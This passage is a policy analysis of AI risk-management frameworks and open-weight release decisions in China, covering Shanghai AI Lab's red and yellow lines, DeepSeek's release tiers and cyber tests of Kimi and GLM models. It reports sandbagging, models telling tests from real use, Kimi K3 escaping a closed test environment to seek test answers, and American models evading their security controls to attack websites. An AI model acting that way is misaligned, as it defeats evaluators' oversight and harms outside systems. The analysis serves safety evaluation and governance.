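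The developer must then define a red line and a yellow line for each serious risk. The red line is an outcome it must never allow, and the yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. The developer tests whether the model has crossed either line. The result puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the safeguards it needs. The developer adds them, reassesses the risk and repeats this until the risk is acceptable. An internal risk committee or review board oversees the work.

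| Zone | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if altered versions would be acceptable too |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Stop development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspend the release and reassess |

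The middle column follows Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first of the lab's test reports. The last column follows Tse and colleagues.

Version 2.0 of the framework has separate red lines for cyber attacks, biological harm, chemical harm, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The lab generally describes red lines as "intolerable thresholds" and yellow lines as "early warning indicators". Because the lines describe outcomes and scenarios, a developer still has to judge which test score means that a model could bring one about.

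### Setting, attacker and capability

Because a model's danger depends on how it is used and by whom, the lab considers three things together: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability (E-T-C). In its analysis of cyber attacks, the environment could be anonymous criminal servers, a network of more than 50 hijacked computers, or a state's isolated machines with a private stock of undisclosed software flaws. The threat source could be a criminal automating cheap attacks, a highly skilled intruder or a government. Capability includes coding, reasoning and tool use as well as hacking knowledge.

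A developer that publishes weights gives up control over both the environment and the threat source. The model becomes available at the same time to all four groups that Tse and colleagues say might misuse it. Ordinary users rely on tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to the original developer's.

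Tse and colleagues conclude that the developer of an open-weight model should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning, and should set the threshold lower than for a hosted model.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a lab sets its yellow line at 24 out of 40 hacking tasks for hosted models and 20 for open weights. Its new model solves 18 tasks through the API, so the hosted version is green. After a professional team fine-tunes the weights, the model solves 23, which is under the hosted limit but over the open-weights limit, so the weights are yellow. The lab could therefore be ready to sell API access to a model whose weights it isn't ready to release.

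A fourth factor, which Tse and colleagues call societal resilience, can push the threshold the other way. It is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Open weights can increase resilience because defenders can use the model too. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If defenders adapt faster than attackers, a capability that was once too dangerous to release may become acceptable.

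This flexibility also makes the threshold easy to dispute. None of the four factors has a unit, and Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh them together in a "holistic judgment". A lab can therefore justify publishing by pointing to better defences, or withholding by pointing to the most capable attackers. Resilience also differs between countries, but published weights can spread across borders immediately. A careful lab would have to consider the least protected places its weights could reach, which could rule out many releases that are safe in most countries.

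The open-weight framework does not treat loss of control as a separate risk, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is open to question, because a provider can shut down a hosted model that starts to misbehave, but nobody can shut down every downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if the evidence changes.

### What the lab tested

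For the 2025 report, the lab tested 18 models available by 10 July that year. Thirteen had open weights and five were closed. DeepSeek and Alibaba made eight of the open ones, and Meta and Mistral made the rest. The sizes ranged from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek's 685 billion. The lab did not test Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen2.5-Max, or any model from Moonshot or Z.ai.

The second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5, February 2026), covers five of the original seven areas.

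| Risk area | What the lab tested in 2025 | Result in 2025 | Covered in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Breaking into servers to find hidden "flags"; building a working exploit unaided | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes, with more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical harm | Finding errors in biology protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusals | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No |
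| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow | Yes, with newer models |
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; hiding abilities during tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes, with agents that expand their own memory and tools |
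| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone | No |

Deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication are all forms of loss of control. The lab did not assign collusion a zone because it treats collusion as a systemic risk, which cannot be assessed from a single model's capability.

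The lab's first cyber test used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked as an agent in an isolated Linux environment with preinstalled hacking tools, and it could use the internet and install more software. The lab imagined an attacker with some knowledge of hacking who uses the model to exploit known weaknesses faster and more precisely.

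The lab also used four large question sets to measure what the models knew about security and computer operations. The biggest, SecBench, has 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions in Chinese and English. These tests are useful for comparing models, but attackers need to do more than answer questions. The second cyber experiment came closer to a real attack, because the model had to analyse a weakness and produce a working exploit on its own.

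*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that no model crossed a red line in any area, but that safety scores for cyber attack, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models. The green result for cyber attack predates Kimi K2 and the much stronger flagships of 2026, so it is little help in judging them.

The 2026 edition also tests ways to reduce the risks, while the first edition concentrated on measuring them. For the risk of uncontrolled AI research, the lab now looks at "mis-evolution", in which an agent picks up bad behaviour as it adds to its own memory and tools. This matters when weights are published, because the people who download a model decide what tools and memory to give it.

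### Where the tests could not settle the zone

In the 2025 edition, the lab could not say whether most models were green or yellow for biological and chemical harm. It said a firmer answer would require detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows dangerous facts, which is weak evidence of how much it would help somebody in a laboratory produce a weapon. The test on finding errors in protocols was more practical, but the lab still considered the evidence insufficient.

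The tests of hazardous knowledge also measured how often a model refused improper requests. Since fine-tuning can remove refusals, two downloadable models with the same biological knowledge should get roughly the same rating, even if one refuses far more often. A score that combines knowledge and refusals could therefore make an open model look safer than it is.

The 2026 edition leaves biological and chemical harm out of its five areas, so it does not settle the question. Another Concordia AI project, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, partly fills the gap. It is an online platform that tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform is separate from the Shanghai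 tests, so a model that crosses its threshold does not automatically fall in the framework's yellow zone.

Good test scores are also less reassuring if a model can detect that it is being tested, and Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The lab tests for "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming to hide abilities. A model that does this well would look weaker in the cyber and biology tests too, and could end up in the wrong zone.

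They propose tests better suited to open-weight models. Before release, a developer would try to tamper with its own model by fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks, editing its weights or merging it with other models. Auditors would need full access to the weights to do the same. The developer would compare the results with what existing tools and models can do, and test again after any major change in the training data, the tools or the form of release. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability in larger models, which would make these tests more important as models grow.

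### DeepSeek-R1-0528 from score to release

DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, was one of the strongest models in the first edition. To put different benchmarks on one scale, the lab gives the weakest model 0, the strongest 1 and the others a value in between:

normalised score = (model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

GAIA, for example, asks 165 practical questions that can involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. The lab gave each model five attempts per question. R1-0528 scored 50.3 per cent, the lowest-scoring model 4.9 per cent, and the highest, OpenAI's o4-mini, 61.2 per cent. R1-0528's normalised score is therefore (50.3 − 4.9) / (61.2 − 4.9), or about 0.81.

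R1-0528 averages about 0.89 across the eleven general benchmarks in the lab's results table, the highest among the open models and second overall to o4-mini's 0.97. Where a risk area has specialised tests, the combined capability score gives equal weight to those tests and the general benchmarks.

This score ranks models against each other. If a stronger model joins the list, R1-0528's score falls even though its abilities haven't changed. The score can help show whether more capable models behave more dangerously, but it can't show on its own that a model has crossed a fixed threshold. To determine that, the lab has to interpret the tests in each risk area.

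R1-0528 was in the green zone for cyber attack and uncontrolled AI research, because no model crossed the yellow line in either. It was probably yellow for persuasion, like most of the models. The yellow results for deception and self-replication came from reasoning models, and R1-0528 is one. The lab probably could not determine R1-0528's zone for biological and chemical harm.

A cautious developer would base its decision on the worst of these zones. Under the 2025 rules, DeepSeek could have offered R1-0528 through its API with stronger safeguards. Under the later open-weight rules, it would have released the weights in stages or only to approved users, at least until it had reduced the persuasion risk. But DeepSeek had already published the weights when Shanghai AI Lab finished testing, so the results could not affect that decision.

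The lab ran R1-0528's general benchmarks through a provider's API, while it ran most of the other open models on its own computers. Results from an API reflect the model as the provider serves it, so they do not show how much capability an attacker could add by fine-tuning the weights.

### Whether a yellow-zone model can be published

Version 2.0 of the framework relies on three main safeguards in the yellow zone, all of which require a provider between the user and the model.

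| Yellow-zone safeguard | With an API | After the weights are public | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | The provider can refuse or remove a customer | Anyone can get a copy | Checks by the websites that distribute models |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them on its own servers | Users can leave them out | Removing hazardous material from the training data |
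| Oversight of where and how people use the model | The provider can see patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see use on other people's machines | Watching public copies and abuse of similar hosted models |

The substitutes are weaker. A website can check the people who download a model, but any of them can upload it elsewhere, and altered copies often omit the original limits on use. Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is more durable, but users can still supply it in a prompt or through a connected database.

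Safety training and data filtering have effects that last after a model's weights are released, but both have to be in place before then. Tse and colleagues write that after release, "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply", which is too strong if taken literally because it leaves out data filtering.

For a yellow-zone model, Shanghai AI Lab suggests releasing it in stages, giving the weights to vetted researchers, limiting downloads to approved users, or offering an API while the developer considers full release. None of these options gives the public the weights immediately, so a strict reading of the rules would keep a yellow-zone flagship model closed, at least temporarily.

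Such a model could later become fully open in two ways. The developer could reduce what the model can do, for example by training a new version on filtered data, and then test whether fine-tuning brings the dangerous skill back. If it doesn't, the new version could move to the green zone. The developer could also leave the model unchanged and wait while defenders use early access to fix the weaknesses it can find, which would make society better able to cope with it.

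Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed the second route more closely, giving security partners access before everyone else. Tse and colleagues cite it as their example of a staged release, but they don't say which zone it was in or what test result a yellow-zone model must reach before its developer can publish the full weights. Without a required result, a staged release could be a real safety check or just a delay before a decision the company has already made.

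*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, with several tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Neither scheme can undo a full release that turns out badly.

Future technology might loosen this limit. Researchers are working on encrypted weights that run only after authorised decryption, and on models that keep dangerous skills in a separate module, which a developer could leave out of the download. If either worked well on large models, a lab could publish the rest of a flagship model and keep control of its most dangerous skills. So far, researchers have demonstrated the modules only at small scale, and nobody has demonstrated the encryption on a frontier model.

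Another problem with the yellow zone is that most models in the 2025 test fell into it for persuasion, so it is little help in deciding which to withhold. If the test covered all 18 models, at least ten were yellow. Only five of the 18 were closed, so at least five yellow models had public weights. Either developers had released several models that needed tighter control, or the yellow line for persuasion was too low to identify the unusually dangerous ones.

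### Whether any company follows the framework

Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute and cannot order a company to adopt its thresholds. A Tsinghua University web page credits the first test report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and says that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted it, but does not name any institution or company.

Z.ai still had no official risk framework of its own in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed none for DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

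Z.ai has since come closest to using the Shanghai framework. The document it wrote with Concordia AI adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 and explains how to apply them to open weights. But helping to write these recommendations does not commit Z.ai to following them, and it has not published zone ratings for its own models.

No public evidence shows that the framework has stopped a release. The 2025 tests found no model in the red zone, the only zone where the rules require a developer to stop. The tests also came too late to affect the release of the open models on the list. Neither Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is known to be connected to a zone rating.

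The Chinese government could give the thresholds more force by turning them into a standard. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, according to The Standard. Officials have their own risk scheme, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix on grading risks.

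### DeepSeek's own thresholds

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that directly governs the release of weights. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Shanghai framework covers the same dangers. DeepSeek also uses the term "red lines", but Yicai Global mentions no link between the two documents.

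DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers for each kind of risk:

| Tier | Model's capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the red lines, reduce the risks and get the ethics committee's approval |
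| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a sufficient margin below the red lines, keep written records and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek says it will not release the model if the assessment finds the risks unacceptable. This is much more specific than the alliance commitments it signed in 2024, and it makes withholding weights one of the normal possible outcomes of the company's own review. DeepSeek also says it remains committed to open weights, and even an L3 model can be open if it passes the assessment.

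A model's tier depends on other companies' models. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on a cyber test, the frontier model scores 80 and DeepSeek's new model scores 60. The new model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although its hacking ability hasn't changed.

The rule makes some sense, because a model weaker than those already available for download probably adds little danger. Tse and colleagues also recommend stricter checks for models that match or exceed the best closed models than for those well below them. But if several labs follow the same rule, each release can make the next one easier to approve, even as the total danger grows. Fixed red lines would limit this, provided labs also check carefully whether models in the lowest tier cross them.

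The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. Those approving a release may therefore include people who built the model or want to launch it. Publishing the test scores and limits behind each decision would let outsiders check the committee's work.

The Shanghai rules put a yellow-zone model under continuing control, which usually means an API or limited access, whereas DeepSeek's policy lets the company publish an L2 model in full once the committee approves it. DeepSeek released its flagship V4 in April, more than seven months before the policy, so V4's successor will be the first flagship released under it.

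## How cyber capability has changed what labs release

Worries about hacking have changed several Chinese releases, though no red line or review committee has visibly stopped one. Between August and November 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each altered a model, or the way they released it, to make it less useful to attackers. Z.ai and Moonshot still published the weights, but Alibaba did not.

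Ding and Anderson wrote in Bloomberg in November that these changes followed a government proposal to ban exports of some attack tools. The dates only partly support this account. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 about two months before the proposal. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after it, which is too little time to filter training data and repeat a large training run. Moonshot may have known about the proposal in advance, but by then it also had the results of outside tests on its previous model, Kimi K3.

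### What outside testers found in Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot launched K3 in July, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly compared K3's hacking skills with those of other models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two government bodies called their results preliminary because they used only a small set of tests.

One of these was ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given the flaw and must build a working attack, called an exploit, in stages. It starts by reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target by running any program on it.

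K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. All of K3's points came from the earlier stages, because it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

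K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average. The other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average, roughly halfway through. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The two best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

This network is easier to attack than real ones because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route in that its designers built deliberately. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if told to and given initial access to the network.

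The comparison with American models also makes K3 look less dangerous than it is. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to the public have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An ordinary criminal would therefore find less difference between K3 and an American model than these scores suggest, or might even find K3 more useful. Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the assessment came out.

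Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a test by a security company, found the same strengths and weakness. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks because it kept track of its progress and recovered when an approach failed. When it looked for new flaws, it did relevant research but did not turn it into a proven attack. These skills are recent. Irregular reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, another hacking test, at the end of 2025.

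K3 was surprisingly far behind at hacking, given that it was only four points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index that month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of general coding but few of hacking. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation. If The Decoder is right, Anthropic's safeguards accidentally made a competitor's open model safer. The effect did not last, because K3's successor became far better at exploits within about three months.

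### A test K3 escaped and attacks with a DeepSeek model

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 left a closed test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute and went online to look for the test answers. Ding and Anderson add that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done that over the summer, after getting around their own security controls.

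The August incident is evidence of a different problem from the July results. The July tests measured K3's ability to attack when asked, but in August it crossed a limit without being asked to. Removing hacking material from the training data might make a model less able to escape, but it doesn't train the model to stay within its limits. To fix this, a lab would have to change how the model behaves when it can't finish a task within the rules.

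Ding and Anderson write that DeepSeek's models have been especially popular with hackers. They report that in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used one of the models in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

The evidence from the 14 countries shows that real attackers use Chinese models, but not how much the model helped. A hacker might have used it to write a better phishing email, or to do something he could not have done without it. The case for withholding weights depends on which it was, and on whether the attackers had downloaded the model or were using it through DeepSeek's API, where the company could have closed their accounts.

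### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task at once and says it improved on all of them.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which summarises the security part of the announcement, reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rise steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this skill to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

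Maier takes this to mean that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That reading is generous, because The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says the reinforcement-learning tasks included vulnerability research, and somebody had to choose or at least accept those tasks. But it is plausible that nobody planned for the skill to grow so much. If so, other labs that scale up their post-training for coding should expect the same growth in their models.

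Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must achieve arbitrary code execution within three attempts. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the filtering.

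| Model | Score on Moonshot's exploit test | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks, or possibly 42 or 63.

### Whether a fall from 90.5 to 81 per cent matters

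If the test has 21 tasks, the filtered version solved only two fewer than the unfiltered one, which could easily be chance. If the filtering did nothing and the two versions differed on only two tasks, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the filtered version failed both. The direction of the result makes sense, since a model with less security training should be worse at security, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

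The three attempts make the difference look smaller than it would be on a single try. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt would solve this share of the tasks:

1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5 per cent corresponds to a p of about 54 per cent, and 81 per cent to about 42 per cent. On average, an attacker would need 1.8 attempts with the unfiltered model and 2.4 with the released one. The extra attempts would annoy someone who pays for computing time, but they would not stop anybody who has the weights and can keep trying. The filtering would matter more if the released model could never solve the two lost tasks.

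The model that Moonshot released is much more dangerous than K3. It is "capability-reduced" only in comparison with a model that the public never had. The extra training alone would have raised the score on Moonshot's benchmark by 57 points, and the filtering removed less than 10 of those, about a sixth. That benchmark measures whether a model can finish an exploit, which both outside tests had found K3 could not do.

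As Maier says, K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent on Moonshot's test is high for a model that anyone can download, although the test is probably easier than ExploitBench. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench. The score therefore doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could break into four out of five real systems.

Moonshot's defence rests on what else is available. The company does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a quote in The Indian Express. Maier puts the defence more precisely, saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

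This works as a release rule, but it has two weaknesses. First, the limit rises whenever closed models improve. If the best public models gained ten points a quarter on such a test, Moonshot could publish weights that scored ten points higher each quarter and still keep its word. Second, the closed models that have been public for three months come with safeguards and account checks, which downloaded weights don't have, so an open model can be slightly worse at hacking than its closed competitors and still give criminals something they could not get before.

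Moonshot's case is stronger when its model is compared with other open models, which is the better comparison. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already better at exploits than the released K3.1 Pro but worse than the unfiltered version. The filtering was therefore just enough to keep Moonshot from publishing the most dangerous open model on its own test. Under DeepSeek's December policy, the same two tasks could move a model from the middle tier to the lowest one. However, Moonshot tested DeepSeek's model itself, and a gap of one task is too small to show which model is better.

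Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that hardly anyone reviews. But defenders need a model that can find flaws, which is the skill Moonshot tried to reduce, so each task the filtering removes also makes the model less useful to them. Moonshot may have considered 81 per cent a reasonable compromise. If so, it was choosing how much hacking ability to publish, and the public can't see how it chose.

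### Whether the reduction lasts, and who has checked it

Tse and colleagues consider data filtering relatively durable. But hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks in K3.1 Pro's training. Anyone trying to restore the lost skill would start with one of the world's best coding models, which already solves most of the exploit tasks. Some of the security material Moonshot removed came from general data, so others can probably find similar material. Fine-tuning such a large model is expensive, but well-resourced groups could afford it.

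The trade publication Forkast warned that users could quickly remove K3's safeguards, but K3 attempted attacks even with them in place. K3.1 Pro's protection is harder to undo because it changes what the model learned, but Moonshot did not filter out much.

Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not perfect, and that no method could eliminate the risk. The filtering seems to have done little harm to Moonshot's model's coding ability. Even with it, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent on the company's long coding test, compared with 55.95 per cent for K3. Moonshot would have to publish the unfiltered version's coding scores to show whether the filtering lowered them at all.

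ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company had verified the exploit scores when the model launched. UK AISI / CAISI and Irregular assessed K3, not K3.1 Pro. Outsiders have been able to download and test K3.1 Pro since early November, and a run on ExploitBench would show whether it can complete the attacks that K3 could not. But they can't check the 90.5 per cent figure without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason not to share widely. Moonshot could let a government institute test both versions on its own premises.

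Even so, Moonshot published more information than most of its competitors. It said what it had removed, reported a score with and without the filtering, and admitted that the model can still find security flaws.

### What Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba did

Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3. Before publishing the weights, it carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August and, according to Ding and Anderson, released the weights the same month, so outsiders waited at most 17 days to download them.

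Z.ai's warnings leave the model as skilled as before but reduce the number of targets. Once an organisation fixes a flaw, it stays fixed whatever people later do to the weights, so the warnings are in one respect more durable than Moonshot's filtering. But they help only with the flaws the reviewers found. The same model can find others when someone uses it on different software, and a small company that runs outdated systems may never get a warning or may ignore it.

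The time for repairs was also short. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Vetted partners had GLM-5.3 before the public, so some warnings may have gone out before launch, but organisations with complicated systems probably needed longer. If Z.ai repeats the process with GLM-5.5, the number of warnings and the share of flaws fixed before release would show whether the delay was useful.

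Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before launching the model in early November. Ding and Anderson give no scores from before and after, so it is hard to judge how much changed. If Tencent filtered the training data, the reduction would apply wherever the model runs. If it trained the model to refuse requests or limited the tools in its own app, the change would be much more effective in the hosted version than in a downloaded one.

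Alibaba announced stronger security with Qwen4-Max and also removed attack-related training data. The reason for removing the data is less obvious with a closed model, since Alibaba can screen requests and close accounts. Filters on a hosted service sometimes fail, however, and a model trained without that data is safer when they do. Alibaba may also have had the smaller Qwen4 models in mind, whose weights it has promised to publish. If it trains them on the same data or on Qwen4-Max's answers, removing the attack-related material would help keep hacking skills out of them too.

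| Model | Main change | What it reduces | What remains once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Security reviews and warnings before the weights came out | Known flaws in other people's systems | The fixes remain, and so does the model's full skill |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Less security material in two training stages | The model's skill, by a small amount | Most of the reduction, until someone fine-tunes the model for hacking |
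| Hy4 | Reduced cyber functions | Unclear | Depends on the method |
| Qwen4-Max | Less attack-related data, stronger safeguards | Skill and misuse of the hosted service | Does not apply, as the weights are closed |

Ding and Anderson write that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have made their models worse at attack and better at defense. A company can do both only to a limited extent, because finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it. But a developer can teach a model to write good fixes without teaching it to build exploits. Separate scores for finding, exploiting and fixing flaws would show whether the companies did this.

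### How American companies restrict their strongest cyber models

Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gives it to selected organisations for defensive security work. It has also let a small group of organisations test the hacking skills of its most advanced systems, in cooperation with the US government.

Restricting access has advantages that no open release can match. Because Anthropic decides who may use the model, it can give defenders the model without removing its cyber skills, and cut off any who misuse it. It can also widen or narrow access later, for instance by admitting more organisations once software makers have fixed the flaws that the model found.

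Limiting access to selected users leaves everyone else without the model. A hospital in a poor country, for example, is unlikely to be on Anthropic's list. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in fits Moonshot's argument that open weights help defenders. Access limits also protect only against misuse by people. They did not prevent the summer's incidents, in which American models attacked outside websites on their own.

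A Chinese lab could copy the American arrangement without giving up open weights. It could publish a filtered model, as Moonshot did, and offer the unfiltered version to vetted defenders through an API. Moonshot already has both versions. Offering both would weaken the argument that filtering hurts defenders, but the lab would no longer publish its most capable model. As models get better at hacking, the published version could fall far behind the unfiltered one.

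Cyber capability has so far had only a small effect on what Chinese labs release, and their practice still differs widely from that of US labs. Anthropic withholds a whole model because of its hacking skills, while Moonshot withheld about a tenth of one skill. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed but has not said that hacking was the reason.

### Biology as the next filter

At an event in Hong Kong in November, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that the hacking ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where they could do real harm. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, knows more about unreleased models than most people, but his remark is weaker evidence than a test result.

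Public evidence on Chinese models is limited. Neither Shanghai AI Lab's inconclusive 2025 tests nor the rising risk indices on Concordia AI's platform show that a Chinese model would be much help to someone trying to make a weapon.

If a lab decided to act, filtering its training data might work better than it has for hacking. Customers pay for coding, and a lab can remove papers on dangerous viruses without making its model worse at coding. Fewer customers need the removed knowledge, and most who need it work at institutions that a company could vet.

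Measuring the result would be much harder. Moonshot could test an exploit by running it, but no responsible lab can test a model's biology skills by making a pathogen. Labs have to rely on questions, harmless substitute experiments and expert judgment, so a drop from 90.5 to 81 per cent on a biology test would be even harder to interpret.

Z.ai's method of briefly delaying publication of the weights would not carry over to biology. An organisation can fix a software flaw within days of a warning, but a new vaccine takes months at best and has to reach millions of people, so a short delay would do very little to prepare anyone. If a model had dangerous biological capabilities that filtering did not remove, its developer would have a stronger reason to keep the weights closed permanently than hacking has given any Chinese lab so far.

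## What Beijing says about open source and its risks

Chinese developers have so far decided for themselves what to publish, and no regulator is publicly known to have stopped a release of weights. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing "certainly has the ability" to intervene, by law or by other means, but has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

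Chinese officials have both praised open source and warned about AI's dangers. President Xi Jinping did both in July 2026 at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Almost none of the main official statements require developers to do anything.

| Statement | Date | Direction | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
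| State Council's AI Plus plan | August 2025 | Spread AI widely | Instructs ministries and local governments |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Caution about open models | Voluntary guidance |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Lead in science and technology | Sets national goals |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | Open source, under control | None, but great political weight |
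| Planning commission's link between open sharing and compliance | Mid-2026 | Openness with conditions | Policy, with no known penalty |
| TC260's rules on releasing and reusing open models | In drafting since mid-2026 | Caution | None until finished |
| Planning commission official's remarks on safety standards | November 2026 | Caution | None |

### Xi's speech and the national plans

Xi told the conference that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI had to be secure and controllable, and called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to keep it "always under human control". Reuters, in *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*, called these his clearest remarks to date on AI safety. Homeland Security Newswire writes that Xi encouraged open source "without conditions".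 He attached none in the sentence on open source, but he did set conditions for AI in the rest of the speech.

The Wall Street Journal and other newspapers took Xi to be endorsing open-source models, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Its author, Alex Colville, is more cautious because the slogan "open source and openness" covers sharing almost any useful research or technology. The four-character slogan comes from China's first national AI plan, in 2017, and the state news agency Xinhua used it in March 2026 for open chip designs. Colville thinks it is vague enough for Beijing to exclude frontier models later. Webster also traces the slogan to 2017 but thinks it now refers to open weights, among other things. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that Xi made no explicit commitment to open models.

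Companies do not seem to have treated the speech as an order. Alibaba announced an open Qwen3.8 two days later, but probably in response to Kimi K3, and by November its flagship was closed again.

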